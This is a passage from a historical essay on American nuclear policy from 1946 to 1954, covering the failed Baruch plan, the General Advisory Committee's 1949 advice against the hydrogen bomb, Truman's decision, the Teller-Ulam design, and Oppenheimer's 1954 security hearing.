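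The consultants had relied on early warning of violations and left governments to decide how to respond. Baruch thought an agreement without certain punishment would be worthless. But punishing the Soviet Union or the United States might mean war, whatever the voting rules. From the Soviet point of view, Baruch's change to those rules would let a council with a pro-American majority authorize action against the Soviet Union.

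Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, then work out controls. The Americans would not disarm without a way to check on the Soviets, and the Soviets would not open their territory while the Americans still had bombs. The negotiations had failed by the end of the year.

Those who blame Baruch can point out that the Soviets had shown cautious interest in the Acheson–Lilienthal report, according to Summerscales, but rejected Baruch's version immediately. Oppenheimer, one of Baruch's scientific consultants, later called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement." He thought the United States should have approached Soviet leaders directly, and that American politicians had preached openness while guarding their secrets. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed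 seven weeks after Baruch's speech, supports his second point. It barred any exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that effective safeguards existed. A treaty would have overridden this ban, but the United States could share little beforehand to show good faith.

The other reading is that Stalin would have refused any version. His scientists were already building a bomb with the help of information stolen from Los Alamos. The original plan would have let a foreign body own Soviet mines and run plants on Soviet soil, and Soviet leaders resisted even ordinary inspections for decades. If the agreement had collapsed, the Americans would still have known how to make bombs, while the Soviets would have interrupted their program. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined."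 They cite conflicting global interests and mistrust growing since early 1945, and find that the American administration had given up hope by mid-1946. They also caution that historians have written much less about the Soviet side.

The second reading is more convincing about the outcome. International ownership, the central idea of the scientists' plan, would probably have been harder for Stalin to accept than the loss of a veto over penalties. Baruch's changes still did some damage because they gave the Soviets an easy reason to refuse. The Americans never found out whether the original plan could have started a serious negotiation. Oppenheimer wrote in 1948 that Soviet non-cooperation was "a most essential part of a true answer," though he thought Americans should also examine their own conduct.

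Oppenheimer had far more influence on the content of policy in 1946 than Bohr had in 1944. The State Department asked for his advice in January, and by June his group's design was the basis of the official American proposal. But he could not stop Baruch from changing it. When governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, they had it inspect nuclear activities but left the mines and plants under national control, an arrangement close to the one his group had judged too weak.

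## The advisers' case against the hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1952

The talks on international control had failed by the end of 1946, but Oppenheimer still had an official way to influence weapons policy. Truman had appointed him to the AEC's General Advisory Committee (GAC), which also included Conant, Fermi and Seaborg, and the other members had elected him chairman. In October 1949, after the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb, the AEC asked the committee whether to start an urgent program to build a hydrogen bomb, the kind of question nobody had put to the critics of 1945.

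### How the Super was supposed to work

Physicists called the proposed hydrogen bomb the Super. They planned to use a fission bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that is fairly cheap to extract. At hundreds of millions of degrees, the deuterium nuclei would fuse and release energy, and the reaction would spread. But by early 1944, scientists at Los Alamos feared that the deuterium would lose heat too quickly. They proposed adding tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that ignites more easily, so that the fission bomb would ignite the tritium and the burning tritium would ignite the deuterium.

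Making tritium for the Super meant making less plutonium for ordinary bombs. Reactors make tritium when neutrons strike lithium, a light metal, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *The Hydrogen Bomb and International Control* (1950) explained that the reactors ordinarily used those neutrons to make plutonium. Half of any stock of tritium also decays in about 12 years, while plutonium lasts for thousands.

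No laboratory experiment could show whether the Super would work. In its report of October 30, the General Advisory Committee (1949) explained that conditions inside the bomb would be so unfamiliar that nobody could fully trust the theory. Only a full explosion would settle the matter, and it might take many. The government therefore had to decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb before it knew whether one was possible.

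If the Super did work, its designers could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding deuterium, but the destruction would grow more slowly than the energy. A blast spreads out in three dimensions, so the distance at which it wrecks buildings grows roughly as the cube root of the energy, and the area it wrecks grows as the square of that distance. A bomb with 100 times the energy would devastate about 22 times the area, and one with 1,000 times the energy, 100 times the area. The GAC put the increase in area at 20 to 100 times. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that such a bomb might cause the kind of damage within 10 miles that the Hiroshima bomb had caused within one.

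Lee DuBridge, the president of Caltech and a member of the GAC, used this relationship to estimate the Super's value. He thought thirty atomic bombs could do the work of one Super against any realistic target. Each Super would need as much fissionable material as four atomic bombs, and making its tritium would take reactor time that could produce the material for four more, so building one would mean giving up at least eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other expenses, DuBridge estimated that the Super would be only two or three times cheaper than atomic bombs for each square mile destroyed.

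### Advice before the Soviet bomb

Most of the scientists who opposed the Super in October 1949 had once supported it. On June 16, 1945, the Scientific Panel rejected a demonstration of the atomic bomb and recommended research on thermonuclear (fusion) weapons. By late September, the panel opposed developing them. Arthur Compton summarized its reasoning in a letter to Henry Wallace, writing that "we should prefer defeat in war to a victory" that depended on such a bomb.

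In early 1947, after the Baruch plan had failed, Fermi urged the AEC to resume work on the Super. Oppenheimer objected weakly and then went along. The program stayed small. According to Galison and Bernstein, Edward Teller recalled that only three senior physicists worked on the Super between 1947 and 1949, for a combined eleven months. The GAC took more interest in the booster, a fission bomb containing a little deuterium and tritium, whose fusion would release extra neutrons to split more of the uranium or plutonium.

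Even Teller, the Super's most persistent advocate, had lost hope of a vigorous program. On August 23, 1949, he listed subjects for a meeting on weapons at Los Alamos and put the hydrogen bomb last. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb six days later.

In September, American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet atomic test. On October 5 Lewis Strauss, an AEC commissioner, proposed a hydrogen bomb effort comparable to the wartime project, and sent his memorandum to Senator McMahon and, through an official, to Truman. The Berkeley physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez had lunch with McMahon on October 10 and told him, on thin evidence, that the Soviets might already be ahead. They pointed out that Peter Kapitza, a leading Soviet physicist, was an expert on light elements, and reasoned that a country behind in ordinary atomic bombs had every incentive to try for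 the hydrogen bomb first. A week later McMahon gave the AEC much the same warning.

The armed forces had not asked for a hydrogen bomb in 1948. Their leaders first formally asked for one on November 23, 1949, after these scientists had campaigned for it for six weeks. Scientists were therefore largely responsible for putting the hydrogen bomb on the government's agenda.

Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war, came close to joining Teller. He changed his mind after a long talk with the physicist Victor Weisskopf, in which they agreed that even winning a war with hydrogen bombs would not leave a world worth preserving. Conant wrote to Oppenheimer that the government would build the bomb "over my dead body." Oppenheimer was less certain and told Conant on October 21 that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon," although he doubted the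 bomb would work and thought it dangerous to rely on it to save the country.

### The report of October 30

Eight of the GAC's nine members met in Washington during the last weekend of October. The ninth, Seaborg, was in Europe but had written to Oppenheimer that he could not conclude that the country should not proceed. Besides technical advice, the AEC wanted to know whether the United States would use a Super, and whether one would be worth 2, 5 or 50 existing bombs. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the committee that the weapon's main value would be "psychological."

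Conant opposed the weapon on moral grounds from the start. Fermi initially thought that the country had to explore it and could decide later whether to use it. Oliver Buckley, the director of Bell Laboratories, saw no moral difference between a given amount of destruction and a multiple of it, and Conant replied that there were grades of morality. By Sunday all eight opposed an all-out program. Lilienthal, the AEC chairman, believed that the committee might have favored the Super without Conant. Oppenheimer also credited Conant with changing his mind, and suggested years later that following Conant might have been a mistake.

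The General Advisory Committee did not ask for fewer nuclear weapons. In the first part of the report, the members said they were not satisfied with the current production of fissionable material. They asked the AEC to study new plants and the use of low-grade ores, and to estimate costs before rejecting any option as too expensive. They wanted more effort on tactical weapons for battlefield use. They also supported the booster and a new reactor to supply neutrons, though the majority insisted that nobody should treat the reactor as a step toward the Super.

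In the second part, the committee estimated that an "imaginative and concerted attack" on the problem had a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years. The estimate proved cautious, since the first large thermonuclear explosion took place three years later. It is also strong evidence, at least for 1949, against critics' later suggestion that Oppenheimer had exaggerated the technical difficulties because he disliked the weapon.

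The committee's moral argument depended partly on its technical one. The committee thought smaller hydrogen bombs would never be an economical alternative to fission bombs. The only reason to build a Super was therefore to destroy a very large area. Few military targets were that large, so in practice the weapon would kill enormous numbers of civilians.

All eight hoped to avoid developing the Super and thought it would be wrong to commit the country to an all-out effort then. They also asked the government to declassify enough information for a public statement. They disagreed about how binding the American refusal should be and explained their positions in two annexes.

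Conant wrote the majority annex, which Oppenheimer, DuBridge, Buckley, the engineer Hartley Rowe and the metallurgist Cyril Smith also signed. They wanted the United States to give up the Super whatever the Soviets did. They called it a possible "weapon of genocide" and thought that owning it would turn world opinion against the United States. They argued that an American program would not deter the Soviets from starting their own, and that if the Soviets used a Super, the United States could retaliate with comparable effect using its large stock of atomic bombs. They also thought the country could set an example and place some limit on war by declining to build the Super.

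Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi used stronger language in their annex, calling the Super "an evil thing considered in any light." But they wanted the president to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it, and the American commitment would depend on the Soviet response. They expected the pledge to be fairly safe even without inspectors, because an advanced program would need a test that other countries could probably detect.

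Galison and Bernstein criticize the committee for never resolving this disagreement. If the majority was right that atomic bombs were enough for retaliation, it did not matter whether the Soviets signed a pledge. Fermi and Rabi made the same claim about retaliation but still wanted a Soviet pledge as a condition, and they did not explain what the United States would lose if only the Soviet Union had the weapon. The loss might have been diplomatic or psychological, and those were the losses that worried the officials who had to decide.

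### Truman decides

The AEC's five commissioners also split. In November Lilienthal (1949) sent Truman a joint memorandum, *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, with the GAC's report attached. He, Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth recommended against developing the Super at that time. Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted Truman to approach Moscow secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction, and to develop the bomb if that failed and the military agreed.

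The commissioners nevertheless accepted the same technical premises. They agreed that the Super would probably work, that the Soviets could probably build it about as quickly as the Americans, and that by 1956 it might not let the United States destroy a much larger area than additional fission bombs would. Because a ship could carry a larger bomb than an aircraft, the weapon might threaten the United States more than the Soviet Union.

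They disagreed about how to respond to a Soviet Super. Dean thought that publicly renouncing the weapon would give Moscow a potential monopoly and frighten Western Europe, without any good effect on the Kremlin. Strauss questioned Smyth in writing, and Smyth conceded that the Soviets could probably build the weapon and might try. When Strauss asked whether the United States could then risk not having it, Smyth wrote, "I don't know," and asked whether the country could risk the international situation it was helping to create.

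McMahon attacked the moral argument in a letter to Truman. He saw no ethical difference between one Super that scorched 1,000 square miles and 143 fission bombs that destroyed the same area, or between Hiroshima and the conventional bombing of Hamburg and Tokyo. The objection was a real difficulty for the GAC, which had asked for more fission bombs in the same report that made the moral argument. DuBridge replied that critics of the Super did not have to call the atomic bomb moral. If the country's moral position was already bad, he asked, "why not make it better rather than worse?"

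On November 23 the Joint Chiefs said it would be "intolerable" for the Soviets to have the Super if the United States did not. In January they added that they did not intend to destroy large cities as an end in itself, and that it was folly to argue about which weapons were more immoral when war itself was immoral. Truman said their report made a lot of sense.

Truman had asked Lilienthal, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson to advise him. Johnson wanted the bomb, so Acheson's vote mattered most. Acheson had worked with Oppenheimer on international control in 1946 and consulted him again. But he could not see how anyone could persuade a "paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. After their conversation Oppenheimer expected to lose, and he apparently gave up a plan to appeal directly to Truman.

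The public had learned of the Super in November, after a senator mentioned it on television and the *Washington Post* picked up the story. Truman ordered government employees and advisers to say nothing. By late January Smyth and Pike were wavering, and Johnson felt Congress might not wait. On January 31, 1950, Johnson, Acheson and a reluctant Lilienthal recommended going ahead at least as far as a test. Truman approved this in a seven-minute meeting and then announced that the AEC would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons," including the hydrogen bomb.

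The next day Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs had spied for the Soviet Union. Fuchs had attended a conference on the Super at Los Alamos in 1946. Oppenheimer doubted that Fuchs could have learned anything useful there, but Fuchs's confession helped persuade Truman to order preparations for production. Truman gave the order on March 10, before anyone knew whether the bomb would work.

Truman received the GAC's advice in full, with the support of the AEC's chairman, and rejected it. Galison and Bernstein consider the decision "virtually inevitable," given Truman's inclinations, pressure from Congress and his trust in Acheson. Some opponents thought they had lost the argument because of secrecy. Polls give this view limited support. About the time of the announcement, 73 percent of Americans approved of building the bomb, but opinion was almost evenly divided on whether to seek a Soviet agreement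 first. By March, 68 percent wanted to try for one. An open debate would probably have helped Fermi and Rabi's conditional proposal more than the majority's unconditional one.

### A new design and a change of mind

After Lilienthal told the GAC of Truman's decision, he wrote in his diary that the meeting was "like a funeral party." Some members asked whether they should resign, and he urged them to stay. Other scientists declined to work on the Super, including Bethe, who told Los Alamos that he would work on it only if war broke out. Twelve physicists, Bethe among them, publicly asked the United States to pledge never to use hydrogen bombs first. Norris Bradbury, the laboratory's director, complained that Oppenheimer was only "neutral" about recruiting and that his attitude influenced others.

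The program was also in trouble for technical reasons. In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found that the Super would be much harder to ignite than Teller had thought, and he and Fermi calculated that deuterium, once ignited, would probably stop burning. The estimated need for tritium kept growing. In November Dean, by then chairman of the AEC, told Congress that building a single hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 or 150 ordinary ones, compared with the eight DuBridge had estimated a year earlier.

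Ulam and Teller found a way around these difficulties in early 1951. The old design relied on a fission bomb to make the fusion fuel extremely hot, while the new one used it mainly to compress the fuel. An exploding fission bomb gives off much of its energy as X-rays, and they proposed using this radiation to squeeze the fuel to very high density. Nuclei in dense fuel collide more often, so more of them can fuse before the explosion scatters them. The hydrogen bomb now looked practical and comparatively cheap.

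Oppenheimer hosted a meeting at Princeton in June 1951 to review the program, and by Teller's account he warmly supported the new approach. Oppenheimer explained in 1954 that when scientists see something "technically sweet," they go ahead and argue about its use after they have succeeded. He was then defending himself against the charge of obstructing the bomb, so he had reason to emphasize his enthusiasm. The new design resolved his technical objections and much of the argument about cost, but not the majority annex's main objection, that the weapon could hardly serve any purpose except killing civilians on a vast scale.

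Other scientists had changed their minds just as often. Galison and Bernstein reject the familiar story of two fixed camps, one led by Oppenheimer and Conant and the other by Teller and Lawrence. They attribute that story to relying too heavily on the transcript of Oppenheimer's 1954 hearing. Their evidence shows that Teller was the most consistent of the major figures.

| Scientist | During the war | Late 1945 to 1946 | 1947 to August 1949 | Late 1949 to early 1950 | From 1951 |
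|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer | For | Against | Reluctantly for | Against | Accepted it |
| Fermi | For | Against | For | Against, if the Soviets also abstained | Worked on it part-time |
| Lawrence | For | Against | Paid it little attention | For | For |
| Bethe | No objection | No objection | No objection | Against | Worked on it |
| Teller | For | For | For | For | For |

The scientists changed their views in response to events. The members of the Scientific Panel turned against the Super because of Hiroshima, and some of them came back to it when the Baruch plan failed. The Soviet atomic bomb divided the scientists, the Korean War quieted many opponents, and the new design convinced Bethe that the United States was in a race it had to win.

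Each change was understandable, but together they weakened the GAC's case. Robert LeBaron, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee, could not understand why a committee that had accepted slow work on the Super for years objected to speeding it up. Strauss reminded Truman that some members had recommended the weapon before Hiroshima. The committee could have answered that a small research project, unlike a crash program, left the decision open, but in its report it never explained why it had changed its position.

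### The proposal to postpone the first test

Oppenheimer tried once more to stop the hydrogen bomb after the new design had appeared. In the late spring of 1952 Acheson set up a panel to study long-term arms control with the Soviet Union. Its members were Oppenheimer, Vannevar Bush, CIA deputy director Allen Dulles and two others, and McGeorge Bundy of Harvard was its secretary. The AEC had scheduled the first full-scale test of the new design for that autumn. Acheson had not expected the panel's members to take up the test, but they recommended postponing it.

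The panel wanted to prevent all thermonuclear testing. Neither country could develop a hydrogen bomb without tests, and the two might still be able to agree on a ban before the first test. Fermi and Rabi had based their 1949 pledge on the same need for testing. A test ban would also be simpler to negotiate than the international ownership of mines and plants that Oppenheimer had proposed in 1946.

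The proposal had no support in Washington. Acheson and the military leaders wanted the weapon, and Smyth, who had opposed the weapon while on the AEC, was now considering how to exploit the test for psychological effect. Oppenheimer's standing had also fallen. His term on the GAC ended that summer, along with Conant's and DuBridge's, and Truman did not reappoint them. Two years later, opponents used his advice on the Super against him at his security hearing.

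Even Truman could not get a short delay. He wanted to hold the test after the November presidential election, to keep it out of the campaign, but the AEC's advisers concluded that this would be too wasteful. The device, code-named Mike, exploded at Eniwetok in the Pacific on November 1, 1952, with the energy of 10 million tons of TNT (10 megatons). It was the size of a house and could not be used as a weapon, but it showed that the design worked.

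### Would waiting have been safe?

Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had followed the GAC's advice. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, written after the government declassified most of the committee's report in 1974, he assumed that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint. In his scenario, the United States would still have improved its fission bombs and tested the booster.

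York began with the actual tests. Two weeks after Mike, the United States exploded King, an all-fission bomb of 500 kilotons, or half a megaton. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. Moscow called it a hydrogen bomb, but it yielded only a few hundred kilotons, probably less than King, and did not use the principle that made Mike's large yield possible. In March 1954 the United States tested Bravo, a 15-megaton bomb that an aircraft could carry. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb of comparable design in November 1955, almost 21 months later, and it yielded a few megatons.

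The Soviet test of August 1953 would therefore not have put the United States behind, even if the country had never started work on the Super. York thought the test would have set off an American crash program with better computers and wider support than the one of 1950, and he estimated that it would have produced a superbomb between September 1955 and April 1956. In his "worst plausible" case, the Soviets would have tested theirs in November 1955, as they actually did, and led by five months at most. In the case he considered most probable, they would have needed until 1957 or 1958, because they would not have learned from Mike that a much better design existed.

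The yields support York's view that a short Soviet lead would not have been a military disaster. He put the Soviet bomb of 1955 at about a fifth of Bravo's yield, or roughly 3 megatons. That is six times King's yield, but by the two-thirds rule it would devastate only a little over three times the area. The United States also had far more fission bombs, and either country would have needed years after a successful test to build a large stockpile.

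York's timetable for the American program is less certain. He assumed that a program begun in 1953 would have found Teller and Ulam's design at least as quickly as the real program did. Bethe had argued in 1952 that the idea came from "a series of accidents" and that nobody could have predicted when it would occur. Bethe was defending Los Alamos against the charge that it had worked too slowly, but if he was right, an American program begun in 1953 might have taken much longer than York thought. Teller considered the design a natural result of earlier work, which fits York's estimate better. Luck could have delayed the Soviets as well, and York knew much less about their program.

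York also measured safety by the damage each side could do. Acheson and the Joint Chiefs worried about that damage and about how allies and the Soviet government would behave if only Moscow had the larger bomb. Comparing yields cannot show how they would have behaved, though a lead of a few months would have given Moscow little time to exploit it.

Restraint also probably would not have achieved much. York thought a delay might have left the decision to Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin, but he put the chance that this would have prevented the superbomb at much less than even. During a break in the October 1949 meeting, Oppenheimer had told Alvarez that the Soviets would not build the weapon if the United States did not. But York found that both countries began high-priority programs at about the same time, in late 1949 or early 1950,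 so Truman's announcement probably did not start the Soviet effort.

York's reasoning supports the 1952 proposal better than the 1949 advice. By 1952 the United States already had the new design and had almost finished the device. If the Soviets had refused an agreement or broken one, the Americans could have tested the device soon afterward, without waiting for another invention. Postponing the test would also have avoided showing the Soviets that such a large explosion was possible.

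## The Oppenheimer security hearing, 1953 to 1954

When Oppenheimer left the General Advisory Committee in 1952, he stayed on as a consultant to the AEC, with a contract that ran until June 30, 1954. The AEC rarely consulted him, but his clearance let other agencies ask his advice on secret matters, and Los Alamos kept sending him reports on its newest weapons. An official who disliked his advice could not stop every agency from asking for it, but could question whether Oppenheimer was fit to know secrets. If the AEC found him unfit, his career as an adviser on nuclear weapons would end.

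Oppenheimer had given powerful people reasons to want his security clearance revoked. In 1951 he contributed to Project Vista, a study that recommended defending Western Europe with many small fission weapons instead of relying on large hydrogen bombs. The next summer he took part in another study that called for more attention to air defense. Both recommendations upset the Air Force, which wanted money for bombers and bigger bombs.

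Oppenheimer's most determined opponent was Lewis Strauss, who had proposed the hydrogen bomb program in 1949. That year, at a congressional hearing, Oppenheimer had publicly belittled Strauss's worries about sending radioactive isotopes abroad. Eisenhower made Strauss his adviser on atomic energy in March 1953 and chose him to head the AEC in June. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an online history that quotes many of the original documents, reports that Strauss told the president he could not do the job if Oppenheimer had any connection with the program.

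The rules had also become stricter. Government employees had previously needed only to be loyal, but an executive order that Eisenhower signed in April 1953 also required that their employment be "clearly consistent with the interests of national security."

### From Borden's letter to the charges

On November 7, 1953, William Borden wrote to FBI director J. Edgar Hoover that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. Borden had been the executive director of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and had studied Oppenheimer's file for years. He had no new evidence, and an AEC security official called the letter "a rehash of old stuff." The FBI judged that Borden had distorted many of the facts, though it still considered Oppenheimer a serious security threat.

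Eisenhower learned of the accusation on December 2. The next day he ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and all classified information. He doubted some of what Borden had written, but Senator Joseph McCarthy, who was accusing the government of sheltering Communists, had already shown an interest in Oppenheimer. According to The New York Review of Books, Eisenhower was eager to prevent an attack from McCarthy.

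Strauss hoped Oppenheimer would leave quietly. On December 21, Strauss and Kenneth Nichols, who had forwarded Szilard's petition in 1945 and was now the AEC's general manager, showed Oppenheimer a list of charges and gave him less than a day to decide whether to resign. Oppenheimer consulted two lawyers in an office that the FBI had bugged at Strauss's request. He refused to resign because resigning would mean accepting that he was unfit to serve the government.

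Nichols sent the formal charges on December 23. Most of them concerned Oppenheimer's Communist friends and donations between 1938 and 1943. In the last paragraph, Nichols alleged that Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb even after Truman approved it, had persuaded other scientists not to work on it and had slowed its development.

In March Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, suggested that the AEC restore the clearance and let it expire unused in June. Strauss and Nichols refused.

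### The Chevalier incident

The most damaging episode in Oppenheimer's file had taken place in his Berkeley kitchen in late 1942 or early 1943. Haakon Chevalier, a friend who taught French at the university, mentioned that George Eltenton, whom they both knew, had a way of getting technical information to the Russians. Oppenheimer said he would have nothing to do with it.

Oppenheimer did not report the conversation for about eight months. In August 1943 he told Colonel Boris Pash, an Army intelligence officer, that an intermediary had made three approaches to people on the project. He refused to name the intermediary. He identified Chevalier only in December, when Groves ordered him to. In 1946 he told the FBI that there had been a single approach, to him, and that he had made up the rest.

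Roger Robb, the trial lawyer whom Strauss had recruited to present the AEC's case, questioned Oppenheimer closely about the interview with Pash. Oppenheimer admitted that the story he had told Pash was false. Later, in the exchange printed in Tribune's *The Inquisition of Oppenheimer* (2024), he could not remember mentioning a man attached to the Soviet consul, and Robb revealed that the government had a recording. Oppenheimer agreed under oath that the story was a "whole fabrication and tissue of lies."

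Nichols thought the 1943 story was the true one. He reasonably asked why Oppenheimer, if he wanted to protect an innocent friend, would have invented a version that made the friend look guiltier. One possible answer is that the invention did Chevalier no harm as long as Pash did not know his name, which Oppenheimer may have expected never to reveal. Oppenheimer had also told the same story since 1946. It is beyond dispute that he lied and that the lie sent wartime investigators after people who did not exist.

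### How Strauss and Robb prepared the case

The AEC appointed a three-man Personnel Security Board: Gordon Gray, a university president and former secretary of the Army; Thomas Morgan, a retired businessman; and Ward Evans, a retired chemistry professor. The board heard forty witnesses between April 12 and May 6, 1954. The hearing was unfair mostly because of what happened outside the hearing room. Inside, Oppenheimer's four lawyers could cross-examine every witness, and the AEC majority later called the hearing just.

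FBI agents listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. According to the historian Priscilla McMillan, an FBI liaison officer delivered at least 273 wiretap reports to Strauss or Robb in the first half of 1954. Robb therefore knew much of the defense's strategy in advance. FBI reports cited in the notes for chapter 17 of *Brotherhood of the Bomb* suggest that agents also tapped Oppenheimer's home telephone.

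Strauss also chose the board members, who spent a week before the hearing studying the government's files with Robb, without Garrison present. The board eventually read about 3,000 pages of this material, roughly the length of the hearing transcript. Oppenheimer never saw the FBI reports in those files.

The AEC also refused to give Garrison documents he had requested, saying that they were secret or that he had no right to them. Robb then had some of them declassified so that he could surprise witnesses with them. Robb got his own clearance in eight days. Garrison had none, partly because he decided in February not to apply and changed his mind only in late March. But Strauss, who had hurried Robb's application, blocked Garrison's when he could have hurried it too.

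These tactics affected the evidence as well as the fairness of the hearing. A witness who has not seen a letter for five years will probably make mistakes about it, and a board that does not know he was refused a copy may take the mistakes for lies. Garrison complained about this at the time. It mattered because the AEC would base much of its decision on contradictions in Oppenheimer's statements.

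### Teller's testimony

Edward Teller testified on April 28. Oppenheimer's biographer Martin Sherwin, quoted in The New York Sun's *Move To Restore Reputation Of ‘Father of A-Bomb’*, said that Robb met Teller the night before and told him things Robb knew would upset him. Sherwin considered this witness tampering.

Teller told the board that he believed Oppenheimer was loyal, but that he had often found Oppenheimer's actions confused and hard to understand. He said he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in the hands of someone he understood better and therefore trusted more. When Gray asked directly about the clearance, Teller said he saw no reason to deny it if the question was whether Oppenheimer would deliberately harm the country, but that it would be wiser to deny it if the question was the judgment Oppenheimer had shown since 1945.

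In Teller's eyes, Oppenheimer's main offense since 1945 had been his advice on the hydrogen bomb. In a letter to Strauss that July, quoted in Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Eighteen*, Teller wrote that he had made "a grave mistake" by implying that a man's opinion could make him a security risk. Strauss and Robb dissuaded him from saying so in public, and many physicists shunned him.

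### What the board and the AEC decided

The board voted two to one on May 27 against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance. On June 29, one day before his contract ran out, the Atomic Energy Commission (1954) announced that it had reached the same decision by four votes to one. Those who voted against him did so for different reasons.

| | Old Communist associations | The lies about Chevalier | Hydrogen bomb advice |
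|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and Morgan, board majority | Counted them, along with later contacts | Counted them, along with later visits to Chevalier | Counted his conduct and lack of enthusiasm |
| Evans, board dissenter | Not enough, since the AEC had cleared him in 1947 | The same | Saw no sign that he had hindered the bomb |
| Strauss, Zuckert and Campbell, AEC majority | Not decisive without the later contacts | Main example of bad character | Disclaimed it, but doubted his truthfulness about it |
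| Murray, concurring | Counted them as disobedience to security rules | Counted them as failure to cooperate | Rejected it |
| Smyth, AEC dissenter | Unimportant | "Inexcusable" but isolated | Found the charges unsupported |

All three board members agreed that Oppenheimer was loyal and discreet with secrets. Papers Past's *Dr. Oppenheimer Suspended* reported that Gray and Morgan nevertheless found a "serious disregard" for security requirements, a "susceptibility to influence" and "disturbing conduct" in the hydrogen bomb program. They also thought he had been "less than candid" with them.

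Gray and Morgan's reasoning about the hydrogen bomb meant that an adviser could be denied clearance for giving an honest opinion and then keeping quiet. They accepted that after Truman's decision Oppenheimer had neither openly opposed the project nor refused to cooperate. But other scientists knew his earlier views, and he had not told them that he had changed his mind. In the passages quoted in Time's *The Atom*, Gray and Morgan concluded that the project would have moved faster with his enthusiastic support, and that this had affected the country's security "whatever the motivation."

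Evans replied that there was "absolutely nothing in the testimony" to show that Oppenheimer had hindered the bomb. He thought that Oppenheimer was less of a risk than in 1947, when the AEC had cleared him, and that denying him clearance now would be "a black mark on the escutcheon of our country."

After protests from scientists, Nichols and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) shifted the emphasis to Oppenheimer's character. The AEC majority opinion cited "fundamental defects" in it and gave six examples. The first was the Chevalier incident, and four others were inconsistent statements about people with Communist ties. The remaining example concerned the hydrogen bomb debate. Oppenheimer had called his committee "surprisingly unanimous" and had not reported Seaborg's letter declining to oppose the weapon. The majority treated this as a question of truthfulness.

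The majority also said that the Gray board had attached no importance to Oppenheimer's opinions on the bomb. This is defensible only if "opinions" excludes his lack of enthusiasm for it, which the board plainly held against him.

It is still unlikely that all four commissioners were punishing him for his advice. Murray (1954), in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, went further than anyone in calling Oppenheimer disloyal, because he defined loyalty as obedience to the security rules. Yet he wrote that the government "cannot command a citizen's enthusiasm" and warned against creating a "crime of opinion." In his own statement, Zuckert (1954) likewise wrote that Oppenheimer's views on the bomb had not influenced him, and that no single incident would have been decisive alone. If both had voted the other way, Oppenheimer would have won.

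The dispute over policy better explains why there was a case. In her 1954 *Partisan Review* essay *The Oppenheimer Case*, the critic Diana Trilling estimated that this dispute took up about two-thirds of the transcript. She had suspected Oppenheimer's motives for opposing the hydrogen bomb until she read the testimony. Afterward she thought the government had reinvestigated him because a dominant faction disliked his way of thinking.

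### Was there a good case for revocation?

Because this was a clearance hearing and not a criminal trial, the government did not have to prove that Oppenheimer had done any harm. The 1954 rules required it to resolve doubts in favor of security. During the war, Oppenheimer had lied to counterintelligence officers about an espionage attempt and for months had withheld the name they needed. An ordinary laboratory employee who did that would almost certainly have lost his job. Oppenheimer also stayed friends with the man he had lied about, and visited him in Paris in December 1953.

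Zuckert added that few people in the government had known as many secrets as Oppenheimer, so the AEC had reason to hold him to a high standard. Even Groves, who had cleared Oppenheimer in 1943, testified that he would appoint him again in the same circumstances but would not clear him under the law as it stood in 1954.

Smyth (1954), the only scientist among the commissioners, argued in his dissent that a security system exists to protect secrets, so character and associations matter only if they make a leak more likely. The government had watched Oppenheimer for most of eleven years, reading his mail and monitoring his calls, and had found no sign that he had ever revealed a secret. Smyth called the Chevalier lie inexcusable but saw nothing like it in the years since. He thought that some of the other supposed lies were lapses of memory and that two depended on a garbled transcript.

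The AEC majority claimed that the hearing had uncovered important new information. That was true of some details, such as the Seaborg letter. But Oppenheimer had admitted the Chevalier fabrication to the FBI in 1946, a year before the AEC, which then included Strauss, cleared him.

A fair board could have denied Oppenheimer a clearance on the Chevalier incident alone. A public finding against him is harder to justify when his contract had one day left. Gray and Morgan wrote that, without the rigid rules, they might have recommended not using him as a consultant. Zuckert rejected that option because other agencies would keep asking for Oppenheimer, and he pointed out that a White House advisory committee under Lee DuBridge already planned to ask for him. This gave the AEC a reason to decide on his clearance, but it also shows that parts of the government still wanted the advice that Strauss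 was trying to end.

By 1954 the government needed Oppenheimer less than it had in 1943, because the United States had hydrogen bombs and other people who could design them. His security file had changed much less over the same period.

### Did the case silence later advisers?

Scientists predicted at once that the case would discourage candid advice to the government. Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, asked the AEC how a scientist could risk advising the government if a board might later measure "the degree of his enthusiasm for some official program." The council of the American Physical Society, whose president was Hans Bethe, warned that advisers would start giving politically safe answers instead of technically sound ones. Most of the scientific staff at Los Alamos also protested.

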